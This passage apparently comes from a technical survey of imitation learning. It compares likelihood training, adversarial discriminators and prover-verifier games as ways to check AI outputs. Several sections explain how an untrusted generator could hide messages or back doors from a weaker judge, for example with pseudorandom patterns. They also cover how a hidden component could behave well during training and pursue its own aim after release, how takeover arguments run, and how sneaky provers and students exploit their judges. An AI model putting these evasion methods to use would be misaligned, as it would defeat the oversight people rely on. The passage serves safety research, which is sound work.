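The score is usually the natural logarithm of the probability, in units called nats. A human answer to which the model gave probability 1 scores 0, one with probability 0.5 scores −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 scores −4.6. In the bug-fixing example, where people choose the small patch (A) 80 per cent of the time, the model's average score is

0.8 log g(A) + 0.2 log g(B)

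A model that gives each answer probability 0.5 has an average log-likelihood of −0.693. The best possible average is −0.500, which a model reaches only by matching the human proportions. The shortfall of 0.193 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the human distribution to the model's. Likelihood training and the adversarial game therefore have the same ideal end point, but they treat an imperfect imitation differently.

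Language models train this way when they learn to predict the next word. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so the log score of the answer is the sum of the log scores of its words. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give a guarantee for this method. Suppose training picks the highest-scoring of N candidate models after n human samples, and one candidate matches the human source exactly. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

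(Hellinger distance from the human source)² ≤ 2 log(N/δ) / n

The Hellinger distance is another measure that is zero only when two distributions are identical. With a million candidates, 10,000 samples and δ = 0.01, it is at most about 0.06. For any quality scored from 0 to 1, the model's average is then at most about 0.06 below the human average. This applies even to qualities nobody thought to measure, such as freedom from back doors, whereas Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covered only the features on their list.

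The weak point is the assumption that some candidate matches the human source exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues show that without this assumption, the squared distance can grow in proportion to the length of the answer, even when a good candidate exists. Small errors early in an answer lead the model to make more errors later. A candidate also scores minus infinity if it gave zero probability to even one human answer, which can rule out a model that is good in every other respect.

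### Retrodiction and its costs

The comparison of human-imitation methods on Arbital calls this approach "retrodiction", because it must be possible to show in hindsight that the actual answer had high probability. Its advantage in that comparison is that hidden messages are not a problem. Suppose people produce photographs of cat drawings, and a secret key sorts the photographs into two groups, each containing half of the human ones. A generator that picks from the first group 99 per cent of the time can signal to anyone who has the key, and a discriminator without the key cannot detect it. But under the log score the generator loses about 1.6 nats per photograph, because half of the human photographs come from the group it rarely picks. Anyone can calculate this loss without having the key or suspecting a message.

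The main reservation on the page is computational. Even if a computer can imitate a person efficiently, there may be no efficient model that provably gives the person's answers high probability. For example, a person might choose two large prime numbers at random and write down only their product. A generator can do the same quickly. But computing the probability that it would produce a particular product requires finding that product's prime factors, and nobody knows a fast way to do this on an ordinary computer.

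Taylor and colleagues described this as a restriction to "reversible" algorithms, which a computer can efficiently run backwards from an answer to the hidden choices behind it. They were discussing variational autoencoders, which generate outputs from hidden random choices and learn to infer those choices from human outputs. An adversarial generator can in principle use any algorithm, since nobody has to calculate the probability of its outputs. Taylor and colleagues asked whether extra information could make more tasks reversible. In the example, the person could also write down the two primes.

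A model that writes one word at a time computes a probability for each word, so its score is easy to calculate. But the writing then becomes hard. To imitate the person, the model would have to compute, as it wrote the last few digits, which endings make the number a product of two large primes. If the model can choose the primes privately before it answers, writing is easy again, but scoring is as hard as before.

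It is also hard to tell from a log score whether a model is doing badly in absolute terms. If a Sudoku puzzle has a million solutions and people choose among them evenly, a perfect imitator assigns a probability of one in a million to the solution a person wrote, which gives a log score of −13.8. On a puzzle with only one solution, the same score would mean the model almost never solves it. For ordinary writing, nobody knows the best attainable score, so a low score may be due to a poor model or to unpredictable people. A discriminator that can check a finished Sudoku grid avoids this uncertainty.

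### What the log score tolerates

Suppose a model imitates people perfectly, except that it moves 1 per cent of its probability to answers no human would give. Each human answer then has 0.99 times its former probability, so the model's average score falls by −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per answer (from −0.500 to −0.510 in the bug-fixing example). But someone who asks the model a hundred questions has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one inhuman answer. If the model instead inserts a back door in one program in a million, its score falls by about 0.000001 nats per program, which would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between human samples.

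Likelihood training heavily penalizes the opposite error. A model that gives a probability of one in a million to something people do say incurs a loss of 13.8 nats whenever a person says it. The training therefore pushes the model hard to cover everything in the human samples, but only weakly to avoid everything else.

A discriminator evaluates the model's own outputs, including the inhuman ones. The 1 per cent of outputs that are inhuman barely affect V either, raising it only 0.007 above its minimum. But the best discriminator returns 0 for each of them, so a generator trained to maximise log D gets an extreme penalty whenever it produces one. This is an advantage over likelihood training, unless the inhuman answer falls in a blind spot or is too rare to come up in training.

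The contrast corresponds to the two directions of the KL divergence. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), likelihood training can be seen as minimising the forward divergence, and REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, as minimising the reverse. The forward divergence is an average over human answers and is 0.01 here. The reverse divergence is an average over the model's answers and is infinite if the model ever gives an answer that people never would.

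An imitator might also reduce the danger of rare errors by asking for help. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) studied an imitator that can query the person it is learning from. They proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the person acting throughout, its probability is also bounded when the imitator acts instead. The queries rapidly become less frequent, but the person has to remain available after the imitator starts work, as in Christiano's scheme of occasional checks.

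### Choosing from answers people have written

In a forum discussion, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a simpler method in which people write a list of answers and the AI system only selects one. Because people wrote all the answers, this method doesn't need a discriminator to judge whether a human could have given the selected answer.

Another participant objected that this severely limits what the system can do, since people want AI systems to solve problems they can't solve themselves. He added that selection only makes it harder for the system to do anything, without making it safe. He preferred a model that predicts the next letter a human would type and learns only from questions that people answered correctly.

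Armstrong thought that alternative could be dangerous if the system searches through a very large number of possible answers, because one of them might be an answer that a person would give only as a prelude to writing something dangerous. He thought the method acceptable if the system first chose its answer and then, in a separate process, wrote it up as a human would, but not if it pursued both goals at once.

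### Hidden aims inside an imitator

A model with a good log score might still contain a part that pursues its own aim. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that this is unlikely to lead to disaster. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. Taking control and then allowing extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and an advanced imitator should imitate humans well.

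Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a hidden part taking over the imitator. For example, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a system able to simulate human planning must itself be able to plan, and could discover that gaining control over people is the best way to achieve its ends. They reply that a simulated plan is only data inside the computer. To imitate someone planning a purchase, a model may work out which emails that person would send, but the argument doesn't show that the model would send them.

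Yudkowsky also argued that predicting well requires deciding where to direct attention, so a predictor may contain a part that has accuracy as a goal and would take over the world's resources to improve it. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part has only ever affected the calculation it belongs to. The simplest explanation of its experience is therefore that its choices affect nothing else, so it would have no reason to try to influence the outside world.

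Of the arguments Cohen and Hutter discuss, one they adapt from the AI researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues comes closest to the fear of an untrusted generator. A hidden part of the model might imitate people well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursue its own aim after release. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training the hidden part would be useful only for approving the output of the part that does the imitating. A component that always answered "yes" would do that equally well, so training should gradually put the hidden part's parameters to better use. They concede that this reply depends on how the network is built and is not conclusive. The concession matters because a hidden part that waits until after training to act does not worsen the model's log score.

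David Krueger, another AI researcher, had argued that acting optimally towards a goal is often a simpler pattern than acting as a human would, so an imitator might learn the simpler pattern instead. Cohen and Hutter answer that no human has ever behaved like an optimal planner trying to take over the world, so the human samples rule this pattern out. When a similar answer came up in an earlier online discussion, *Just Imitate Humans?*, Krueger called it a very good argument but had not decided how conclusive it was. He imagined a neural network that learns through a series of sudden insights, which might discover planning in general before it learned the limits of human planning, and be dangerous until then.

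A critic of the 2025 argument observed that nobody knows what people would do with total power, because nobody has had it. The samples an imitator learns from therefore include no one in that position, so it would have to guess how a person would behave. This weakens the claim that an imitator would never seize control more than it weakens the claim that, if it did, it would not choose extinction.

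### When reinforcement learning adds something

Likelihood training can fall short even when every demonstration is correct. A demonstration shows that one answer is correct but, as *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) points out, not whether any other answer is. With a checker, the learner can find out whether its own answers are right.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, give an example where maximising likelihood can fail. Every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and either only 0 is correct or both are. The expert always answers 0, which is consistent with both cases. A model that maximises likelihood over all the policies allowed in either case will answer 0 to the questions it has seen, but may answer 1 to every new one. If only 0 is correct, the model can be wrong almost all the time, however many demonstrations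 it has had.

Their alternative learns from the same demonstrations without reinforcement learning. The learner starts with a list of possible standards of correctness, each with a weight of 1, and picks the answer whose accepting standards have the greatest total weight. When it sees the expert's answer, it discards every standard that rejects that answer, and doubles the weight of any standard that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the learner's. The total weight never rises, while the weight of the true standard doubles with every mistake, so with a million possible standards the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. In the example it always answers 0, which both standards accept. The failure therefore comes from trying to copy how the expert chooses among correct answers, although the task only requires giving a correct answer.

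Reinforcement learning may help when judging an answer is simpler than producing one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train a model on people's preferences between pairs of answers. One trains the model on the preferences directly. The other first trains a reward model to predict the preferences, then uses its scores to train the model further. The paper proves that, under ideal conditions, both methods give the same result if the model and the reward model can represent the same set of judgments. Training a reward model first adds no new information about what people prefer.

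In their experiments on summarising text, training a reward model as a judge and then training the summariser against it nevertheless gave better summaries than training the summariser directly, even with the same data and starting model. Several explanations failed their tests. The remaining explanation is that a simple judge is easier to learn than a good writer, and that training against the judge narrows the search to writers that a simple judge would rate best. Supporting this, a reward model much smaller than the summariser picked out good summaries almost as well as one of equal size. These judges predicted preferences rather than telling human work from generated work, but a discriminator could have the same advantage wherever the relevant difference is easy to recognise.

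Reinforcement learning can also find good answers that nobody has demonstrated. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved everything a model wrote during 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They then gave the original model likelihood training on the saved outputs, both right and wrong, without rewards. On a set of logic puzzles, the original model's success rate was 71.9 percentage points lower than the reinforcement-trained model's. Repeated likelihood training on only the last step's outputs reduced the gap to 0.9 points.

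The order of the examples mattered. When Sheng and colleagues trained the model on the saved outputs in reverse order, its score on a mathematics test rose from about 57 to 70 per cent, then fell back to 57 as training reached the earlier, weaker outputs. Much of what reinforcement learning does therefore seems to be discovering better outputs, which likelihood training can then copy with little compute. Likelihood training on human samples has no such way to improve on what people have already shown.

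Developers who want more than imitation therefore tend to add a reward, which brings back a judge that the model may learn to exploit. A common safeguard penalises the model for moving away from the original imitator, measured by reverse KL divergence. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this safeguard becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor, one that weighs many hypotheses about how a trusted person behaves. The safeguard could fail, for example, if the imitator gives 1 per cent of its probability to an action no person would take. Under the log score, a model that always took that action would incur a penalty of only 4.6 nats, which a large enough reward would outweigh.

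## Whether a limited discriminator can judge a stronger generator

When developers add a judge to an AI system's training, the judge is often less capable than the system. It may be a person reviewing programs they couldn't have written, or a small model used because it costs less to run than a large one. Such a judge can still be competent if checking an output is much easier than producing it. But some differences between human and generated outputs are hard for any judge to find.

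### When checking is easier than producing

Checking a finished Sudoku grid means looking for repeated digits in its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Almost anyone can do this in a few minutes, while solving the puzzle can take a long search. The gap grows on larger grids, because the work of checking rises only in proportion to the number of cells, but every known solving method can take exponentially long on the hardest puzzles.

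In Arbital's version of the example, people always solve the puzzle. If the generator solves it 30 per cent of the time, a discriminator that labels every valid grid human and every invalid grid generated is right about all the human grids and 70 per cent of the generated ones, or 85 per cent overall. If the generator's valid grids have the same distribution as people's, the distance between the two sources is 0.7, so the best possible accuracy is (1 + 0.7) / 2, which is also 85 per cent. The discriminator therefore does as well as an ideal one, even if it can't solve the puzzles itself. Once the generator solves every puzzle, this discriminator is no longer useful, because it can't detect anything else, such as a message hidden in the choice between several solutions.

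A small judge can also learn to check without being given the rules. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025), a language model had to complete strings of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. The researchers collected 441 prompts on which the model made mistakes, and trained a single-layer judge to tell the faulty strings from correct ones. After training on 792 strings, it correctly classified 93 per cent of the remaining 90, averaged over ten runs. However, the judge's input was the language model's own internal representation of each string. Much of its ability therefore came from the model it was judging, so it was not independent, though it needed little compute.

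### What a discriminator of fixed size can miss

Goodfellow's proof that the generator must reproduce the human distribution assumes a discriminator with no limits. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) asked what it means for a generator to pass when the discriminator is a neural network with p adjustable parameters.

Imagine a generator that has stored m human samples and outputs one of them at random each time. Its distribution is very far from the human one, which covers an enormous number of possible outputs. Yet a given discriminator's average score on the m samples will probably be close to its average on human work in general. By a standard inequality, if scores lie between 0 and 1, the two averages differ by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2mε²). For N different discriminators, the probability that at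 least one of them finds a difference larger than ε is at most

2N exp(−2mε²)

This becomes tiny once m is well above log N / (2ε²). A network's parameters can vary continuously, but very small changes hardly affect its scores, so only a limited number of networks are effectively different. That number grows roughly exponentially with p, so log N is roughly proportional to p, and the generator needs to store only about p/ε² samples.

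The exact condition that Arora and colleagues proved is

m ≥ c p Δ² log(L L′ p / ε) / ε²

Here c is a constant. Training applies a function, such as a capped logarithm, to the discriminator's output. Δ bounds the size of that function, and L′ bounds its steepness. L bounds how fast the discriminator's output changes with its parameters. If the condition holds, with probability at least 1 − exp(−p) no discriminator of this size separates the stored samples from the human distribution by more than ε.

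For a discriminator with a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives 100 million stored samples, leaving out the constants and the logarithm. A discriminator that labels each output human with probability D would then be right at most 55 per cent of the time. Showing it more human samples doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size. Arora and colleagues also proved that a mixture of generators can pass in this way however complicated the human distribution is, if each generator can come close to producing any single output.

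More encouragingly, their analysis shows that with enough training samples, a generator that passes on those samples will also pass on fresh ones, against every discriminator of the same size. A pass does not show whether the generator would also pass against a larger discriminator.

The blind spot in this example isn't dangerous in itself either, because a person produced every stored output and the generator's only fault is repetition. But the example shows that even the best discriminator of a given size can miss a large difference.

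### The birthday test

Comparing a generator's outputs makes it easy to detect repetition that is hard to detect one output at a time. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used this to measure the variety of real image generators. Their test relies on the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of only 23 people is more likely than not to include two who share a birthday. Duplicates become likely when the sample size approaches the square root of the number of possibilities. If a batch of s images contains a duplicate about half the time, the generator can probably produce only about s² different images.

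Two generated images are almost never identical in every pixel, so Arora and Zhang looked for near-duplicates. A program picked out the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and the researchers judged by eye whether any were duplicates. They tested a standard generator trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. At least half of the batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate, which suggests that the generator could produce fewer than 160,000 different faces. Combining three generators and three discriminators did not noticeably increase the variety. With another design, duplicates appeared in batches of about 1,000, which implies about a million different faces. The duplicated faces differed from the nearest training photographs, so the generators had not simply memorised those photographs.

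Arora and Zhang then enlarged the discriminator while keeping the other settings fixed. The estimated number of faces rose almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. This agrees with the theory, though they described the experiment as a crude first test. The estimate can also be too low. A generator that produced one face 10 per cent of the time would soon repeat itself even if its other faces were all different, though it would also be a poor imitator.

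### What no practical discriminator can find

A large enough discriminator could detect the repetitive generator by storing all its outputs. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed that some generators can probably evade detection even by discriminators much larger than themselves. The proof relies on a cryptographic assumption about pseudorandom generators.

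A pseudorandom generator is a fixed calculation that turns a short string of random bits, the seed, into a longer string that looks random. With a 50-bit seed and a 200-bit output, it can produce at most 2⁵⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, or about one in 10⁴⁵. Someone with unlimited time could list everything it can produce and check whether a given string is on the list, but the list doubles in length with every extra bit in the seed. The pseudorandom generator is secure if no test of polynomial size does noticeably better than guessing at telling its output from truly random strings. "Polynomial" means the test's size grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length, such as its cube.

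Chen and colleagues assume that secure pseudorandom generators exist in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. The computer scientist Oded Goldreich proposed a leading candidate. In the version they used, the designer picks five random positions in the seed for each output bit, once and for all. If the seed has the bits a, b, c, d and e in those positions, the output bit is

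a ⊕ b ⊕ c ⊕ (d AND e)

where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The seed bits 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1, for instance, give an output of 1. Nobody has proved that this calculation is secure, but cryptographers widely believe that generators of this kind exist, and several broad families of algorithms provably fail to break Goldreich's.

The theorem applies to any human distribution that a simple neural network could produce and that isn't concentrated on a small number of outputs. Under the assumption, some generator network of polynomial size, with a fixed number of layers, remains far from this distribution in Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that outputs would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. But no discriminator network can tell the two apart to any useful degree if its size, its depth and the rate at which its output changes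 with its input are all at most polynomial. The theorem covers networks of ReLU units, a common type that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

The proof builds the generator network from the pseudorandom generator, which a small network can compute because each output bit depends on only a few seed bits. If a polynomial-size discriminator network could tell the outputs from truly random strings, an ordinary circuit of polynomial size could do the same by simulating that network, which would contradict the assumption. The generated distribution is far from the target because an m-bit seed gives at most 2ᵐ outputs, too few to approximate a varied distribution. Chen and colleagues then extend the argument from bit strings to continuous quantities such as pixel brightness.

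They also tried Goldreich's calculation with a 50-bit seed and a 200-bit output. They trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers, to tell its strings from random ones. None did better on new strings than a discriminator that always returns 1/2. This result is consistent with the theorem, but a test of four small networks and one training method can't show that every discriminator would fail.

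If the assumption holds, a generator can sometimes fool a discriminator that is much larger than it or that has unlimited samples. A proof without such an assumption is probably far off, because Chen and colleagues show that proving an explicit generator can fool even fairly small discriminators would settle long-standing open problems about the limits of computer circuits.

### What the theorem leaves open

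The theorem shows that such generators exist under the assumption, but not that training would find one. Chen and colleagues consider it quite unlikely that ordinary adversarial training ever would. This is reassuring for an image generator that starts from random parameters, but less so for an untrusted generator that has already learned cryptography, because it might deliberately use a pseudorandom pattern to hide a message in choices that look arbitrary.

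Chen and colleagues also ask whether the difference matters. If no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the generator's outputs from real ones, the outputs should be good enough for people and for any later program that uses them. This argument is strong when nobody using the outputs has information that the discriminator lacks, but it fails if someone has, for example, the key to the messages hidden in the cat photographs.

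A judge with access to the generator's workings could also do better. Given the seed behind an output, the judge can rerun the calculation and see whether it produces the same string. Knowing only the generator's parameters would not help the judge assess individual outputs, because the theorem covers even discriminators designed with full knowledge of them. But by inspecting the generator, the judge could find that its seed is too short to produce the variety of human work.

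### Failures too rare to see

Some failures are hard to detect only because they seldom happen. Suppose a generator behaves exactly as people do, except that once in 10,000 outputs it does something no human would do, and suppose the discriminator recognises this act perfectly whenever it occurs. The distance between the two sources is 0.0001, so the best accuracy on a single output is

(1 + 0.0001) / 2 = 50.005 per cent

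V is only about 0.00007 above its minimum. The generator looks almost perfect by either measure, although it would commit about 100 such acts in a million outputs.

Average accuracy is a very poor way to discover the problem. The typical random error in an accuracy measured on n outputs is about 0.5/√n, so reducing it to the 0.005 percentage points in question takes 100 million outputs. Looking for the act itself takes far fewer. The probability of seeing at least one case in n independent outputs is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is 63 per cent after 10,000 outputs and 95 per cent after about 30,000.

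The number of outputs needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so detecting an act that occurs once in a million outputs takes about three million outputs. If the discriminator recognises only one in ten of the acts, the number for the original generator rises from 30,000 to 300,000. These calculations also assume that the generator fails as often in testing as in use.

When a check takes little compute, developers can apply it to every output after release as well as to a test sample. A program that checks Sudoku grids would block an invalid grid even if only one in 10,000 were invalid and testing had found none. A discriminator used this way has to recognise the failure and raise few false alarms, but its accuracy on an even mixture of human and generated outputs hardly matters.

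### Provers and verifiers

A weak judge may not have to find every fault on its own if the generator learns to supply evidence, such as the missing part of a Sudoku grid. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed a game for this purpose in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. A powerful but untrusted network, the prover, sends a message about a yes-or-no question. A weaker, trusted network, the verifier, reads the message and answers the question. Training rewards the verifier for correct answers and the prover whenever the verifier answers "yes", correct or not. The verifier has to learn how to judge, unlike a set of unit tests.

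A method of checking should be complete, meaning that some prover can always convince the verifier when the answer is yes, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier when the answer is no. Anil and colleagues found that whether a method achieves both depends on whether the prover or the verifier commits to a strategy first.

If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information. The verifier can adapt to the prover's strategy, so any clue to the truth will count against the prover whenever the answer is no. The prover's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". When half of the answers are yes and the messages carry no information, the verifier can only return 1/2, and the penalty is 0.69. Informative messages could make the verifier nearly certain of each "no", and the penalty could then grow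 without limit.

If the verifier commits first, before it knows the question, the prover faces a fixed standard of evidence. If that standard is complete and sound, the prover can do no better than to send a valid proof whenever one exists, and the verifier makes no mistakes. Anil and colleagues proved that, if the verifier is capable of applying such a standard, the game's only stable outcomes are complete and sound methods. If the verifier knew the question in advance, it could choose the right answer to that one question without learning to check anything. When both sides commit at the same time, a good method is stable once found, but the verifier may also settle into ignoring the prover.

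In one experiment by Anil and colleagues, the verifier had to determine the colour of a small plus sign in an image but could examine only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of the plus. When the image didn't contain the colour it was arguing for, it sent the location of the most convincing patch, and the verifier learned to reject these patches. The researchers then froze the verifier, trained the prover further against it, and used a separate program to search directly for misleading messages. At least 99 per cent of the verifier's "yes" answers were still correct. A verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover was wrong every time it answered "yes" under the same attacks.

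### Results with language models and human checkers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, they first trained a small verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, then trained a larger prover in two roles. They rewarded the prover in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. They trained the next verifier on solutions from all the provers so far.

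The method worked when the verifier's initial training used between about one-thousandth and one-sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. At one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers. A larger verifier was not always better, since one as large as the prover did not become harder to deceive from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest this happened because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, but they couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

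They also asked people to judge solutions in 45 seconds each. When training rewarded the prover only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. With the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and far more of them were correct. Training the prover to write solutions a small model could check evidently made them easier for people to check too.

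The sneaky prover's errors also became subtler over the rounds, and the checkers caught fewer of them. This finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws, however. Kirchner and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that the verifier learned from problems with known answers. Their method would be harder to use for detecting back doors, because developers would first need many programs that they knew to be safe or unsafe.

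Making solutions easy to check also reduced accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60 per cent of the test problems, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models. The solver learns only to get the right answer, and the translator rewrites the solution so that a smaller verifier can check it. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer and is penalised for a convincing argument if that answer is wrong. In its sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and writes a convincing argument for a wrong one.

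The solver was right on 57.0 per cent of the test problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9 per cent. A prover that Kim and Lee trained by a method similar to the older game was right on only 22.3 per cent. They concede that this prover may have scored low partly because it couldn't reason privately before writing its proof. The translations became shorter and more structured during training, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check.

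The division of work suits questions with a short final answer, because it is easy to check that the translator has kept that answer. It is harder to apply to software, where a translation would have to preserve everything the program does, including any back door.

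## Whether the discriminator's verdict survives training against it

Trusting a discriminator requires it to be robust, which depends partly on whether it is frozen or co-trained with the generator. The bug-fixing example shows why this matters even if the discriminator starts out perfect.

### Overshooting a frozen discriminator

People choose the small patch (A) 80 per cent of the time, the generator starts at 50 per cent, and the best discriminator returns 0.615 for A and 0.286 for the complete rewrite (B). If developers freeze the discriminator at that point and use its output as the reward, a generator that gives A with probability a earns on average

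0.615a + 0.286(1 − a) = 0.286 + 0.330a

The reward is about 0.55 when the generator gives A 80 per cent of the time, as humans do, and rises to 0.615 when it gives A every time. Training therefore pushes the generator past the human share. Using log D as the reward doesn't change this, because any fixed pair of scores that favours A has the same effect.

The discriminator's scores correctly described a generator that gave B too often, but they are out of date once the generator has changed. The overshoot reduces the total variation distance to the human answers from 0.3 to 0.2, but V, calculated with an up-to-date discriminator, rises from −1.285 to −1.237, further from its minimum of −1.386. By the game's measure, the generator now imitates the human answers worse than it did at the start, because it never gives B.

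The usual penalty for moving away from the original generator can prevent the overshoot. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of h(y) / g(y), calculated for the original generator, minus β times the reverse KL divergence from that generator. The best policy then produces A and B in the ratio 4^(1/β) to 1. With β = 1 the ratio is 4 to 1, which matches the human share. With β = 0.5 it is 16 to 1, or 94 per cent A, and with β = 2 it is 2 to 1, or 67 per cent A. So training against a frozen discriminator can in principle make the generator match the human distribution, if the discriminator's scores are exact and the penalty has the right weight.

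Real scores contain errors, and the penalty only limits their effect. If the discriminator overrates an answer by e, the best policy gives that answer about exp(e/β) times as often as it should. With β = 1 and an error of 5, an answer that should appear once in 10,000 outputs would make up about 1.5 per cent of outputs.

### Retraining the discriminator

Suppose that developers retrain the discriminator once the generator gives only A. The new scores are

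D(A) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 1) = 0.444

D(B) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0) = 1

B now scores 1 because only a person could have given it. The generator can raise its reward by giving B again, so retraining the discriminator pushes the generator back towards giving B as often as people do.

The outcome depends on how far the generator moves before the next retraining. If it moves all the way to the higher-scoring answer, it will give only B. The retrained discriminator then returns 1 for A and 0.167 for B, so the generator goes back to giving only A. This cycle can repeat forever, and the generator never gives a mixture of answers at any one time.

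The generator can settle if it changes less in each round. Suppose that in each round developers fully retrain the discriminator, then raise the generator's share of A by half of A's score minus B's score. The share goes from 50 per cent to about 66, 75, 79 and 80 per cent, and stays there because both answers now score 1/2. If they instead raise it by twice the difference, the share jumps to 100 per cent, then to zero, then back to 100.

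A discriminator that learns too slowly can also cause swings. When the generator's share of A answers passes 80 per cent, the discriminator may still favour A because it has learned mostly from earlier outputs. By the time it begins to favour B, the generator's share is well above the human one, and the same delay occurs on the way back down. The problem is much larger in real systems, because they have countless possible answers and can't fully retrain the discriminator in each round.

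### An experiment with GPT-5-Chat's answers

Ye and colleagues compared the two kinds of discriminator while training small "student" models to imitate a "teacher", GPT-5-Chat. They call this method generative adversarial distillation. The students had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations.

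In the frozen version, the student first underwent likelihood training on GPT-5-Chat's answers. A discriminator then learned to tell the fixed student's answers from GPT-5-Chat's. Finally, the discriminator was frozen and the student trained on its scores. In the co-trained version, after a joint warm-up, the student and discriminator each learned from the other's latest behaviour.

With the frozen discriminator, the student began to exploit the reward after about 300 steps. Its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), while GPT-5-Chat's averaged about 330 on the main test set. This may have happened because the discriminator had learned to associate slightly longer answers with GPT-5-Chat. That association might have been correct for the answers it had seen but badly wrong for answers four times as long. Ye and colleagues did not test this explanation.

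The co-trained version reportedly stayed stable for thousands of steps with no sign of reward hacking. A full run took about 2,400 steps, a third of which were warm-up. The 14-billion-parameter student's final score on the main test set, with GPT-4o as the judge, was 52.1, compared with 50.6 after likelihood training alone and 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat itself.

Answer lengths give some reason for caution. After co-training, that student's answers averaged 439 tokens, compared with 322 before any training on GPT-5-Chat's answers. The student had moved away from its teacher's typical length, although much less than with the frozen discriminator. Ye and colleagues also chose which saved version of each student to report partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length, so the published scores come from versions that had passed a separate check for the most obvious symptom.

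Co-training also needed a balance between the two models. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below likelihood training alone. Giving a 3-billion-parameter student a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8. This fits Christiano's advice to keep Eva and Arthur about equally strong, but it poses a problem for anyone who hopes to gain trust simply by using a much more capable discriminator.

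Even when the game is stable, the generator may not reproduce everything the reference source does. In a small demonstration, Ye and colleagues trained a student to imitate a teacher that produced the numbers 0 to 9. The teacher's distribution had several separate peaks, but the student's could have only one. Likelihood training spread the student's answers over all the numbers, while adversarial training concentrated them around part of the teacher's range. The generator in the bug-fixing example could return to 80 per cent because it could produce any mixture of A and B.

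### Keeping old outputs

A discriminator trained alongside a generator can lose the ability to detect faults that the generator has stopped showing. Ma and colleagues describe a student model whose bad answers at first contain invented facts. After an update, it mostly refuses to answer instead. A discriminator that learns only from the latest outputs then sees no more invented facts and may stop penalising them, so the student can return to inventing them. Christiano had proposed training Eva (the discriminator) against all past strategies of Arthur (the generator) for a similar reason.

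Ma and colleagues kept a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, each containing a prompt, GPT-5-Chat's answer and an earlier answer from the student. Once the pool had filled, it supplied half of the discriminator's examples at each step, without changing the total number. The student learned only from the discriminator's scores for its newest answers.

The discriminator's average error is then half its error on new comparisons plus half its error on old ones. To reach an average of 0.1, its error on the old comparisons must be 0.2 or less, so it can't do well while ignoring them.

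The pool also makes the scores less extreme. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the teacher gives answer A 80 per cent of the time and answer B otherwise, while the student gives A only 20 per cent of the time. A discriminator trained only on new answers scores A higher than B by 2.77. If recent versions of the student gave A half the time and their answers make up half of the student examples, the gap falls to 2.01. The discriminator still rewards the student for giving A more often, but the student's latest change affects the score less.

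Old answers can also mislead the discriminator. Suppose the bug-fixing generator has overshot to 100 per cent A, but half of the discriminator's generated examples date from when it gave A and B equally. The mixture contains 75 per cent A, which is below the human share of 80. The best discriminator then returns 0.516 for A and 0.444 for B, so it still rewards A when it should reward B. The error lasts until newer answers replace enough of the old ones. Ma and colleagues' pool covered only about 16 steps, which limits how long such an error can persist. In their theory, the pool improves the scores if it reduces their random error by more than the systematic error it introduces.

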